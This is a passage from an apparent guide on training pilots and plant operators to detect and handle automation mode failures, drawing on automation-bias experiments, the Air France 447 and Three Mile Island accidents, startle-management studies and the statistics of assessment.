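A trainee who has only used working automation has had little reason to check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of alerts, without checking for oneself. Researchers in Berlin studied whether people check automation more after seeing it fail.

The participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system whose five subsystems normally ran by themselves. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which then showed their data for ten seconds.

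Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed the results of 23 engineering students. All were told that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew it. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis.

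| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the data per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little, since 80% of those who had only heard it overlooked the first missed fault. They learned quickly from experience, and by the second missed fault the groups performed about equally. But experience of missed faults did not help trainees catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by their group in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid reported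 nothing.

In a further experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a three-hour test a week later. One group trained with a reliable aid, one with an aid that missed faults and one with an aid that misdiagnosed them. The group that trained with the aid that missed faults was very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The groups began the test with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

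So trainees seem to learn to distrust only the particular function that failed. This is sensible, because a system with an unreliable alarm may still diagnose faults reliably. Instructors therefore have to make each function fail at least once in training.

Even one failure can have a lasting effect within a session. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students with an automated diagnostic aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

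In the longer sessions, the early failure sharply lowered the students' trust in the aid. Their trust partly recovered, but they kept checking, opening 97.4% of the data needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This is about the best result an instructor could hope for, since the students kept using the aid and checking it. However, the sessions lasted only about two hours, and a failure in an airliner may not recur for years.

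A thorough check does not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened all the data that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. It is therefore more useful for an instructor to ask what the reading would have been if the automation had been right than to ask only whether the trainee checked.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more bleakly, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in experts or novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because exposure to automation failures during training made some errors much rarer but did not eliminate any of them.

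### How to build a session on mode failures

An instructor can combine these findings into a procedure. Parts of it go beyond the experiments, particularly including normal runs and telling trainees nothing about what is coming.

1. Choose one principle that applies to several failures. "The radio altimeter can fail" describes a single event. "Find out which sensor the active mode is using, then choose a mode that does not need it" applies to many.
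2. List the faults that call for the principle and trace each one through the dependency map. Include at least one fault for which the usual remedy is wrong, so that the trainee has to diagnose before acting.
3. Vary what does not matter, such as the time, the place, the weather and the side of the aircraft. Vary the symptoms too, by having the same fault occur in different modes.
4. Mix the faults with each other and with normal runs. Some normal runs should contain something odd but harmless, so that the trainee also practises deciding that nothing is wrong.
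5. Tell the trainee that any run may be normal or contain a fault, and nothing more.
6. Debrief after every run, including the normal ones. Ask what the trainee noticed first, which sensor she suspected, which other modes use it and what she would have seen if she had been wrong.

*Determining the Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training* (Sepulcri, 2024) used several of these elements with 17 pilots who were learning an unfamiliar autopilot. The pilots began with normal runs. In the later runs, an instrument failed and they had to continue in the most automated mode that still worked. They knew that a failure was possible in any run, but not what it would be or when it would happen.

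Sepulcri also put some of the pilots under pressure during training. This made them more anxious but had no significant effect on their use of the autopilot or their test performance. The groups were small, but the result gives no reason to make a session stressful for its own sake. Because the pilots' results varied so much, Sepulcri recommended giving them more guidance and designing tighter scenarios. This fits van Leeuwen and colleagues' finding that hints improved pilots' diagnoses.

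### A two-hour session

Here is an invented plan for the light twin-engine aircraft in the Delft autopilot experiments. It is based on the principle that a mode is no more reliable than the sensor it uses. The plan assumes that the pilot has already learned which modes need the pitot tube and which need the static port, and that the standby instruments have their own tube and port.

| Run | Flight and active mode | Hidden fault | What the pilot can notice | Good response |
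|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb in Flight Level Change | None | Steady speed | Predict the next mode change |
| 2 | Climb in Flight Level Change | Pitot tube blocks halfway up | Displayed speed and nose keep rising | Vertical Speed, standby airspeed |
| 3 | Level in Altitude Hold, gusty air | None | Speed jumps about on both instruments | Compare them and leave the mode alone |
| 4 | Descent in Flight Level Change | Pitot tube blocks just before the descent | Displayed speed and nose keep dropping | Vertical Speed, standby airspeed |
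| 5 | Climb in Vertical Speed | Static port blocks | Altitude freezes and the nose keeps rising | Pitch Hold, standby instruments |
| 6 | Descent in Vertical Speed, late change of altitude | None | The aircraft does as instructed | Make the change and confirm the mode |
| 7 | Level turn in Altitude Hold | Elevator motor sticks | The aircraft does not follow the guidance bars | Fly by hand and follow the bars |
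| 8 | Climb in Vertical Speed | Pitot tube blocks | The climb is normal but the displayed speed rises | Stay in the mode, keep the power on, use the standby airspeed |
| 9 | Descent in Flight Level Change, busy radio | None | Steady speed | Continue |
| 10 | Descent in Vertical Speed, busy radio | Static port blocks | Altitude freezes and the nose keeps dropping | Pitch Hold, standby instruments |

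Runs 2 and 8 have the same fault in the same phase of flight, but in run 8 the autopilot ignores the false speed, and the danger is that the pilot will react to it by reducing power. A pilot who has only learned to switch to Vertical Speed whenever something looks wrong will do well in runs 2 and 4, but in runs 5 and 10 Vertical Speed is the mode causing the trouble.

Ten runs of about five minutes, each with a three-minute debrief, take 80 minutes. That leaves 15 minutes for a briefing and 25 for a longer discussion at the end. The instructor can give a hint if the pilot gets stuck on a new fault, but should give none in run 10, which repeats the fault from run 5 with different symptoms.

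All the faults in this plan occur without a warning message. If the real aircraft has a system that names faults, the instructor should add a run in which that system names the wrong sensor. In the Berlin experiments, practice with missed faults did not protect people from wrong advice.

### How such sessions go wrong

Pilots at the same airline talk to each other, so by the second week everyone may know that the static port blocks in run 10, and the session becomes another announced drill. Asking them to keep quiet is unlikely to work for long, so it is more practical to prepare many versions and let the instructor draw one at random. Three faults, three phases of flight and two starting altitudes give 18 combinations. Trainees can still help their colleagues by passing on the principle instead of the answer.

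A trainee who diagnoses a fault, such as one in the static port, before the readings are enough to identify it has probably heard about the scenario. The instructor can ask her for the evidence and change the fault in the next run.

Trainees can also learn the wrong lesson from a simulator. If the programmer changes only the displayed speed, the simulated autopilot still gets the correct value and carries on normally, when the real one would raise the nose. The programmer should instead introduce the false value at the sensor, so that it reaches everything that uses that sensor. Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS had a similar gap, because they left out the false sensor reading.

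Landman and colleagues produced their stall with a sudden tailwind and a hidden change of trim, which they acknowledged was somewhat unrealistic. This was acceptable in an experiment because it gave every pilot the same stall, but a trainee who had to diagnose the cause would have been looking for something that doesn't happen in service. Before using a mode failure in training, an instructor should therefore fly it with someone who knows the real system, and compare the result with the dependency map and the software version in the airline's own aircraft.

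The hardest problem is that trainees expect something to fail whenever they enter a simulator. They watch the instruments more closely than they would on an ordinary flight, so they get little practice in noticing trouble when they are relaxed. Landman and colleagues avoided this with their cover story. Pilots said that believing a new part of the session had begun took them out of "performance mode". An airline could use such a trick once or twice, but after that trainees would expect it and might stop believing their instructors.

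Normal runs are a more durable remedy if there are enough of them to keep the trainee from staying on alert, but too many will use up expensive simulator time. None of these experiments tested what proportion of normal runs works best, so the four in ten in the plan above is a guess. An airline could also put an occasional mode failure into a session about something else, such as a new route, and hold other sessions in which nothing fails.

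Trainees who expect a failure may also find one that isn't there. In run 3, a pilot might mistake the gusts for a blocked tube and disconnect a working autopilot. The instructor should count this as an error, including when assessing the pilot's competencies. Otherwise the pilots who do best in the simulator may be those who have learned to switch everything off.

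## What to do when the mode is unknown

A pilot who has trained with unpredictable failures still needs a procedure for the first half-minute of a real one, before she knows what has failed. It has to work even if her first explanation is wrong. She monitors, notices that something is off, stabilises the aircraft, simplifies the automation and only then diagnoses the fault.

### Monitoring and noticing

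Many airlines require one pilot to read each mode change aloud and the other to check it. The callout makes at least one of them look at the display and gives the other a chance to object.

Pilots left to themselves look at the mode display surprisingly little. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, with Sarter on the team. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers changed the runway, altitudes and speeds so that the pilots had to set up the automation repeatedly. They also artificially altered the mode display three times to see whether the pilot would notice.

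The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to verify modes they had selected and often missed changes the automation made on its own. In other cases they noticed the annunciation but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. An eye-tracking camera cannot detect that last kind of failure. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot can look straight at an indication without becoming aware of it.

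A callout has the same weakness, because a pilot can say "hold" without thinking about who is now controlling the speed. It works better if she also says what the aircraft should do in that mode, and then checks that it does. The callouts below are invented but fit the accidents and incidents described earlier.

| Situation | Callout | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 737 slowing to 144 knots on approach | "MCP speed, 144" | The speed steadies at 144 and the thrust levers move forward |
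| 777 after the pilot has moved the thrust levers in FLCH SPD | "Hold, thrust is mine" | On the final approach the speed stays at 137 knots with the engines near 56% |
| MD-88 after a change of climb rate | "Vertical speed, 5,000 still armed" | The climb slows as the aircraft nears 5,000 feet |
| Ship steering in NAV | "Nav, satellite position" | The depth and the Loran-C position agree with the chart |

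The pilot should decide what she expects before she reads the display. On flight 1951, a pilot who expected MCP SPD would have had reason to question the ambiguous word RETARD.

Later NASA work on training pilots to monitor follows similar reasoning. It treats monitoring as a cycle in which the pilot asks a question about the aircraft's situation, looks for the answer and updates her understanding. This is more demanding than scanning the instruments more often, and it depends on what she knows. A pilot who has never heard that HOLD blocks the low-speed safeguard will not ask about it.

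### Stabilising with known settings

For a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular nose angle and thrust produce a predictable speed. A pilot who no longer trusts the airspeed reading can therefore set a known combination and be reasonably sure that the aircraft is neither stalling nor going too fast, even without knowing which sensor has failed or what the autopilot was doing.

Manufacturers make rough nose angle and thrust settings a memory item. On Airbus aircraft of the A330's generation, the setting above 10,000 feet was five degrees nose-up with climb thrust. The crew would hold it only until they could level off and look up exact figures. In steady cruise, it is often even simpler to keep the nose angle and thrust in use just before the failure.

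A memory item helps only if the pilot realises that she needs it. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, gave 24 airline pilots the same drifting airspeed fault as in the earlier experiment on varied practice, with the known pitch and power settings on a checklist in the cockpit. Only half the pilots reduced thrust from full power within two minutes. One of them decided to fly by pitch and power only after reasoning aloud that the aircraft could not be flying at the displayed 50 knots.

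### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's pitot tubes. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". This indirect mode change mattered because the computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal law but not in alternate law.

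Both copilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA lists a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed for each of them in the 2008–2009 training season, and their sessions in that part of the programme took place about six and four months before the accident. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to fly with questionable airspeeds. The claim about airspeeds contradicts the training records, unless it too refers only to high altitude.

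The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the failure. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, with its nose about 2.5 degrees up.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. The left speed display falls from about 275 to 60 knots | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
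| 2:10:16 | The nose reaches 11 degrees within ten seconds | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
| 2:10:18 to 2:10:25 | Failure messages fill the screen | He reads them out in no clear order |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is right again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | At the other pilot's urging, the pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat |
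| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | He selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| About 2:11:42 | All the recorded speeds soon become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again | The pilot flying pushes the nose down |
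| 2:14:28 | The recordings end | |

Within eleven seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, one of the pilots had correctly named the symptom. But neither called for the procedure, and BEA lists the crew's failure to connect the lost speeds with that procedure among the events that led to the accident. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The magazine Aviation Safety remarked on what the crew could have achieved by only holding the nose angle and thrust.

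Once the aircraft had stalled, the memory item was no longer enough. The crew had to push the nose well down and keep it there, but the stall warning may have misled them. According to Aviation Safety, the A330's stall warning did not sound when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so it was silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, the measured speeds recovered enough to set the warning off again, so the correct action appeared to cause it.

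BEA's 41 safety recommendations included a review of how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds, and a cockpit alert when the flight director's guidance disappears and when it comes back. The guidance bars had disappeared on flight 447 although nobody had switched them off. *Startled* (Ranaudo, 2019) recounts that BEA also wanted pilot training to include unexpected situations. BEA attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to startle and to the emotional shock of the autopilot disconnecting.

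The case is strong evidence that a crew may not use a procedure even if they have it and have practised it once. It is weaker evidence about whether the procedure was good, since nobody on board started it.

### Techniques for startle and surprise

If shock kept the crew of flight 447 from making the connection, a short routine for recovering from shock might help. Several research groups have taught pilots such routines, with mixed results.

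The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed a method for managing startle for the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It borrows the words "unload, roll, power" from the drill for recovering an aircraft from an unusual position. To "unload", the pilot sits back, takes a deep breath and checks on the other pilot. To "roll", he calls out what he observes without interpreting it. "Power" means deciding what to do. EASA's *Startle Effect Management* gives the number of KLM pilots trained as 40 in its summary and 44 in its results. They had an hour and a half in the classroom and about an hour of coaching in the simulator.

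Before any training, instructors had scored 19 of the pilots on an approach in which the main screens went blank. Those scores can be compared with those from the final test, in which lightning froze the panel for selecting autopilot modes.

| What the instructor looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Called out observations before interpreting them | 42% | 84% |
| Checked on the other pilot | 21% | 68% |
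| Stayed calm and made no sudden movements | 89% | 79% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant among the measures tested for significance. The fall in self-control amounts to a difference of two pilots. The study had no untrained group and used different failures before and after training, so some of the gain may have come from practice in the simulator or an easier second test. Pilots also score well on the measure by doing what the course told them to do, which does not show that they flew better or chose more wisely.

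Pilots gave the course 8.3 out of 10, but the habit did not last well. Two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had experienced a startle or surprise in the meantime, and only one had used the technique to control his emotions during it. (Seven said they had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.)

Landman and colleagues' 2020 experiment did have an untrained comparison group. Twelve airline pilots learned the mnemonic COOL (calm down, observe, outline the problem, lead) and were told to deal with any immediate threat before using it. Twelve others had only the introductory lesson on startle and surprise. All 24 then flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone through four failures: a flap that extended on only one side, cargo that slid towards the tail on take-off, a false stall warning and drifting airspeed.

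| Average share of criteria met | COOL | No mnemonic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions, such as landing with less flap | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The pilots with the mnemonic made significantly better decisions but initially controlled the aircraft significantly worse. When the cargo shifted and the nose pitched up, five of the eight pilots whose recordings showed the order of events began calling out observations before recovering the aircraft. One took his calming breath while it was stalling. Landman and colleagues suspect that some were too eager to try the method they had just learned, which is plausible in an experiment about that method. The side effect is still serious, because the pilots had agreed beforehand that flying came first.

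One possible remedy is to include flying in the mnemonic. Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tested "aviate, breathe, check" with 25 airline pilots in two of the same failures. The pilots found it more useful than COOL when the cargo shifted, but it had no significant effect on their stress, mental effort or decisions about the flaps. The study could have missed a modest benefit because it was small and the ABC group happened to be more anxious by temperament. It could also have missed a modest harm because its performance measure covered only the choice of flaps, not how well the pilots controlled the aircraft.

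Outside the laboratory, pilots may not use such a technique at all. In *Pilot evaluations of a non-verbal startle and surprise management method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) added a technique of this kind to regular training at the airline Luxair. An eight-minute video taught pilots to turn their heads slowly from the side window across the instruments to their colleague. In the next exercise, nine of 38 Boeing 737 pilots and four of 18 turboprop pilots did so. Many of the others forgot or thought the situation did not require it. Pilots particularly disliked looking out of the side window.

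An adapted form of the KLM technique, the "reset method", has been in airline use since 2017. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 airline pilots about it and found that one reason for not using it was the urge to act quickly, which the method is meant to restrain.

Tying the routine to the aircraft instead of the pilot's feelings may be more promising. Ranaudo describes a simulator study by the airline pilot Michael Gillen, who trained 40 crews to use callouts to identify and stabilise an undesirable situation. Gillen reported that the training helped at both high and low altitude, but found that identifying the problem mattered most for success. Until someone shows that breathing exercises improve flying in the first seconds after a failure, an airline should teach them for use after the aircraft is under control.

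### Stepping down to a simpler mode

Once the aircraft is stable, the pilot can stop using automation she doesn't understand. She might replace the programmed route with a heading and rate of descent she selects herself, or turn the automation off and fly by hand. Each step leaves fewer hidden rules and sensors that can affect the controls. The two crews who flew the Turkish Airlines 737 just before its accident did this and landed safely.

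Each step also takes away something the automation was doing, and the pilot has to take over that job.

| Step | What it removes | What the pilot must now do | When it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the programmed route to a selected heading and vertical speed | Dependence on the computer's route and calculated path | Observe altitude limits and watch the speed | High ground is near, or the selected rate lets the speed decay |
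| Autothrottle off | Thrust changes from an unknown mode or false input | Set the thrust and keep checking the speed | She is busy and assumes that something still protects the speed |
| Autopilot off | Commands from an autopilot she cannot predict | Fly by hand | The aircraft is at high altitude, or another system relied on the autopilot |

The last case happened on Asiana flight 214, when the autopilot was off, the autothrottle was in HOLD and neither the crew nor the automation was controlling the speed. The pilots had moved to a lower level of automation, but the new combination was harder to understand than the previous one. A pilot who reduces the level of automation should therefore say who or what now controls the path and the speed. If she cannot say what controls the speed, she should control the thrust manually.

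On flight 447, the automation stepped down by itself. It handed two surprised pilots an aircraft that was harder to fly by hand at that altitude than near the ground, without the usual protection against a stall. Manual control is a poor refuge for someone who has not practised it in those conditions. (The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar problem with the stiff trim wheel.)

Sometimes the best step is to leave the automation alone. If two independent sources show that the aircraft is holding its height and speed, the pilot can use the time to think. If a medical pump in an unclear mode is delivering a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure, the nurse needs another supply ready before stopping it. A training designer can identify these cases in advance by using the dependency map to check what stops when the operator switches each mode off.

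### Three Mile Island and procedures that start from symptoms

Nuclear operators cannot switch a reactor to manual control the way a pilot can take the controls of a plane. The nuclear industry changed its emergency procedures after an accident in which the operators acted on a wrong diagnosis.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling circuit and should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

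The valve's light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open, and the operators had no direct indication of the valve's position.

Emergency pumps started automatically and added water. The operators then saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the circuit. Their training had stressed the danger of filling the circuit completely, so they cut back the flow. But the level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser. The reactor was losing water, and about half the core melted.

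Procedures at the time were organised by event. An operator first had to diagnose the event, such as a coolant leak or a burst steam generator tube, and then open the matching procedure. If his diagnosis was wrong, he would follow the wrong instructions, or none. After the accident, the US regulator made plants revise their procedures, and the industry developed versions that start from what the operator can measure.

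The version for reactors built by Westinghouse has the crew check six safety functions, in order of priority, while they work on the particular fault:

| Function | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subcriticality | Has the chain reaction stopped? | Neutron measurements |
| Core cooling | Is the fuel being cooled? | Temperature at the core exit, margin to boiling |
| Heat sink | Can the steam generators carry the heat away? | Their water level and supply |
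| Integrity | Is the reactor vessel safe from cooling too fast under pressure? | Temperature and pressure |
| Containment | Is the building holding in steam and radioactivity? | Pressure and radiation inside it |
| Inventory | Is the right amount of water in the circuit? | Pressuriser level |

At Three Mile Island, the temperature and pressure would have shown that the water was boiling or close to it. A crew following these checks would have had to keep the emergency water flowing, whether or not they knew about the valve. The pressuriser level, which misled the real operators, now belongs to the last function on the list.

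These procedures have known weaknesses. They rely on instruments, so a false reading can mislead the crew just as a false diagnosis can. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami cut power to most of the instruments, and when workers restored a water gauge at Unit 1, it showed water covering the fuel when the fuel was exposed. Protecting one function can also threaten another, since cold water that cools the core can overstress the vessel. And a crew working through a long flowchart may stop checking whether the steps are working.

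Some faults still need a diagnosis. If a steam generator tube bursts, the operators have to find out which generator is leaking before they can isolate it. This is why Westinghouse's scheme kept procedures for particular events alongside the six checks.

On flight 447, the A330's procedure was for "unreliable" airspeed, so the crew had to judge the airspeed unreliable before they would look for the procedure. A procedure that began with the symptom, such as an autopilot that disconnects for no clear reason, could have told them to set the nose angle and thrust at once. This would have removed one step, but it might not have been enough, since one pilot had already said that the speeds were gone.

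### Diagnosing last

Before anyone looks for the cause, one pilot should be flying and doing nothing else. On flight 447, the pilot reading out failure messages was also trying to get his colleague to descend. In a crew of two, the other pilot can compare independent sources and use the dependency map to work back from the symptoms.

A small, reversible test can separate two explanations. To find out whether a mode still responds to her inputs, a pilot can select a slightly different heading and see whether the aircraft turns. The pilot with the false 50 knots considered a riskier test, slowing down towards a stall to find out whether the reading was true. Comparing the reading with the known pitch and thrust settings would have been safer.

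A pilot may never find the cause of a failure, but can often land safely without knowing it. None of the 24 pilots in Landman and colleagues' 2020 experiment worked out that the cargo had moved. Most blamed the elevator or the trim. But they could all observe that the nose was hard to keep down and that flaps had made it rise in earlier flights. That was enough for some to extend the flaps early, at a safe height, or to land without them. One pilot from the group without the mnemonic selected full flaps anyway and lost control.

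## Testing the training and keeping the skill

A test of mode-failure training has to score diagnosis and flying separately, because a pilot can land safely without diagnosing the fault, or diagnose it correctly and still come close to a stall.

### What to measure

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave 16 airline pilots three instrument failures in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify the faults. First one altimeter lagged, then one heading indicator read wrong, and finally a blockage made every airspeed reading false.

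| What the pilot did | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Compared other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false airspeed until the stick shaker went off, and half of them set off the shaker at least four times. An examiner who scored only the diagnosis would still conclude that the pilots handled the false airspeed best.

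A written test is a still weaker guide, because the question itself tells the pilot that there is a problem to explain. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment, the written test also missed the advantage of guided training. A better test would record four things in the simulator:

- Correct diagnosis. After the flight, the pilot names the part that failed and what it affected. The examiner decides beforehand which answers count.
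- Time to a safe state. The examiner defines the safe state for each failure, such as a steady speed with no warning active, and sets the limit by how fast the failure does harm. A pilot who never reaches the safe state counts as a failure and does not drop out of the average.
- Wrong mode selections. These include every switch to a mode that uses the failed sensor, even if the pilot soon corrects it.
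- Performance on an unpractised failure without notice. The airline keeps some faults out of the training altogether and hides one of them in a session with another purpose.

As in the training sessions, some of the flights should have no fault.

A pilot who has encountered one hidden failure will look for the next, so each session yields about one unexpected trial, and good evidence is slow to collect.

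### How many trials a pass mark needs

Suppose an airline wants to claim that its pilots handle a certain kind of failure at least 90% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each trial. For 28 trials this comes to 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. So 29 independent trials without a miss are the fewest that support the claim with 95% confidence, meaning that pilots with a true rate of 90% or less would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. If the airline wants to allow some misses, it needs more trials:

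| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show at least 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

Many of the experiments on pilot training had about ten pilots per group. If the true success rate is 90%, there is a 35% chance that all ten pilots will succeed, and ten successes out of ten support only a claim that the true rate is at least 74%. In the varied-practice experiment, nine of ten pilots landed on the runway, which on its own is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. Groups of ten were large enough to show that varied practice worked better than predictable practice, but far too small to certify any pilot.

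A pass mark of 29 out of 29 is also harsh. Pilots who succeed 95% of the time would fail it about three times in four, and even pilots who succeed 99% of the time would fail it one time in four. An airline that doesn't want to reject good training has to pay for more trials and allow a few misses.

The trials must also be independent. An airline can get 29 independent trials by picking 29 pilots at random and giving each the failure once, provided they don't warn each other. Repeating the failure 29 times with one pilot would not work, because after the first trial she would know what was coming. The result describes the airline's pilots as a group, on the failures tested. It is weak evidence about any one pilot, because a group in which nine pilots always succeed and the tenth always fails also has a success rate of 90%.

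### Grading behaviour instead of manoeuvres

Examiners cannot test every pilot with 29 surprises, so they have to infer from a few exercises how a pilot would handle an unfamiliar failure. In a traditional check, the pilot performs a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as a rejected take-off, a stall recovery and a landing with one engine out, and the instructor marks each against set limits.

In competency-based training and assessment, the instructor grades the pilot on the same nine competencies in every exercise. They include workload management, problem solving, application of knowledge and management of the automated flight path. Each competency has a list of observable behaviours. For workload management, these include delegating tasks, verifying them and recovering from interruptions.

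Supporters argue that no list of manoeuvres can cover what might go wrong in modern aircraft. Mike Miller, who directs training engineering at Boeing's services business, told FlightGlobal in 2026 that a pilot who manages her workload well during an electrical or hydraulic fault should be able to do the same in a failure nobody had imagined. He also thinks debriefs become more useful, because the instructor can tell a pilot that she had trouble with crew communication instead of that she struggled with the take-off. (Boeing sells this training to some 60 customers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.)

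Miller's argument depends on transfer, and the varied-practice experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because it found no measurable benefit for an unrelated fault. Workload management may be general enough to carry over, but knowing which altimeter feeds the autothrottle is too specific, and a pilot could show excellent teamwork without knowing it.

The FAA supports the principles of the method but has not endorsed it. Since 1990 its voluntary Advanced Qualification Program has let US airlines use performance data to adapt their training. In November 2023 an FAA advisory committee warned that operators switching to the new method might lose parts of existing guidance that work well and harm the way pilots develop critical knowledge.

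In 2025 the United States took its objections to ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, in a working paper co-sponsored by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. The sponsors complain that there have been "no comparative trials against conventional training" and that instructors often grade the same performance differently. In an informal IFALPA survey, instructors also found grading throughout a simulator session excessively complex. The sponsors want to keep the current minimum training hours until there are enough data to judge the method.

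These objections are more to how ICAO has set up the method than to the idea. In 2019 the United States had joined Canada and Singapore in urging ICAO's members to embrace competency- or evidence-based training. IFALPA's *Competency Based Training and Assessment* (2018) called it a reasonable alternative, but only if its users develop, implement and maintain it properly.

About three-quarters of national regulators allow some training of this kind, according to FlightGlobal. But of the 67 states that answered an ICAO survey in 2023, 52% had not introduced the method and only 10% had introduced more than half of it.

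The FAA accepted its committee's advice to study the method, and told FlightGlobal that it intended to begin the review in 2026. It does not appear to have published any results by early October. The claim that competency-based training prepares pilots better for unfamiliar failures is plausible, but no comparative trial has tested it.

An airline can check the agreement between its instructors without waiting for the FAA by having two of them grade the same recorded sessions independently. The airline should look mainly at how often both fail the same pilot, rather than at their overall rate of agreement, because two instructors who each pass 90% of pilots at random will agree 82% of the time. For mode failures, instructors should also grade behaviours that they can clearly mark as done or not done. "Left the mode that used the failed sensor" is easier to grade consistently than "showed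 good awareness of the automation".

### What fades without practice

A pilot who passes a test after training may not pass it a year later. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped their flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

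Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. Besides the instrument failures, Casner and colleagues tested how well their 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, could fly by hand and navigate without the flight management computer. Their manual control was mostly sound, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand and 2% when using the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

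The pilots did worse at navigation. All of them had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it without the computer's route to refer to. They could tune the beacons but made serious errors because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without such an error.

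Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This may mean that pilots who follow the automation closely keep their skills better. But people who find it hard to concentrate might do worse in any test, whether or not they have spent years flying with automation.

The study tested its pilots once and had no earlier scores for them, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. The 1971 study measured skill before and after a break, but its pilots had stopped flying completely. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that diagnosis, the skill pilots need in mode failures, fades faster than handling. Neither shows how fast an airline pilot who flies every week loses skill.

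Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument indications in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults.

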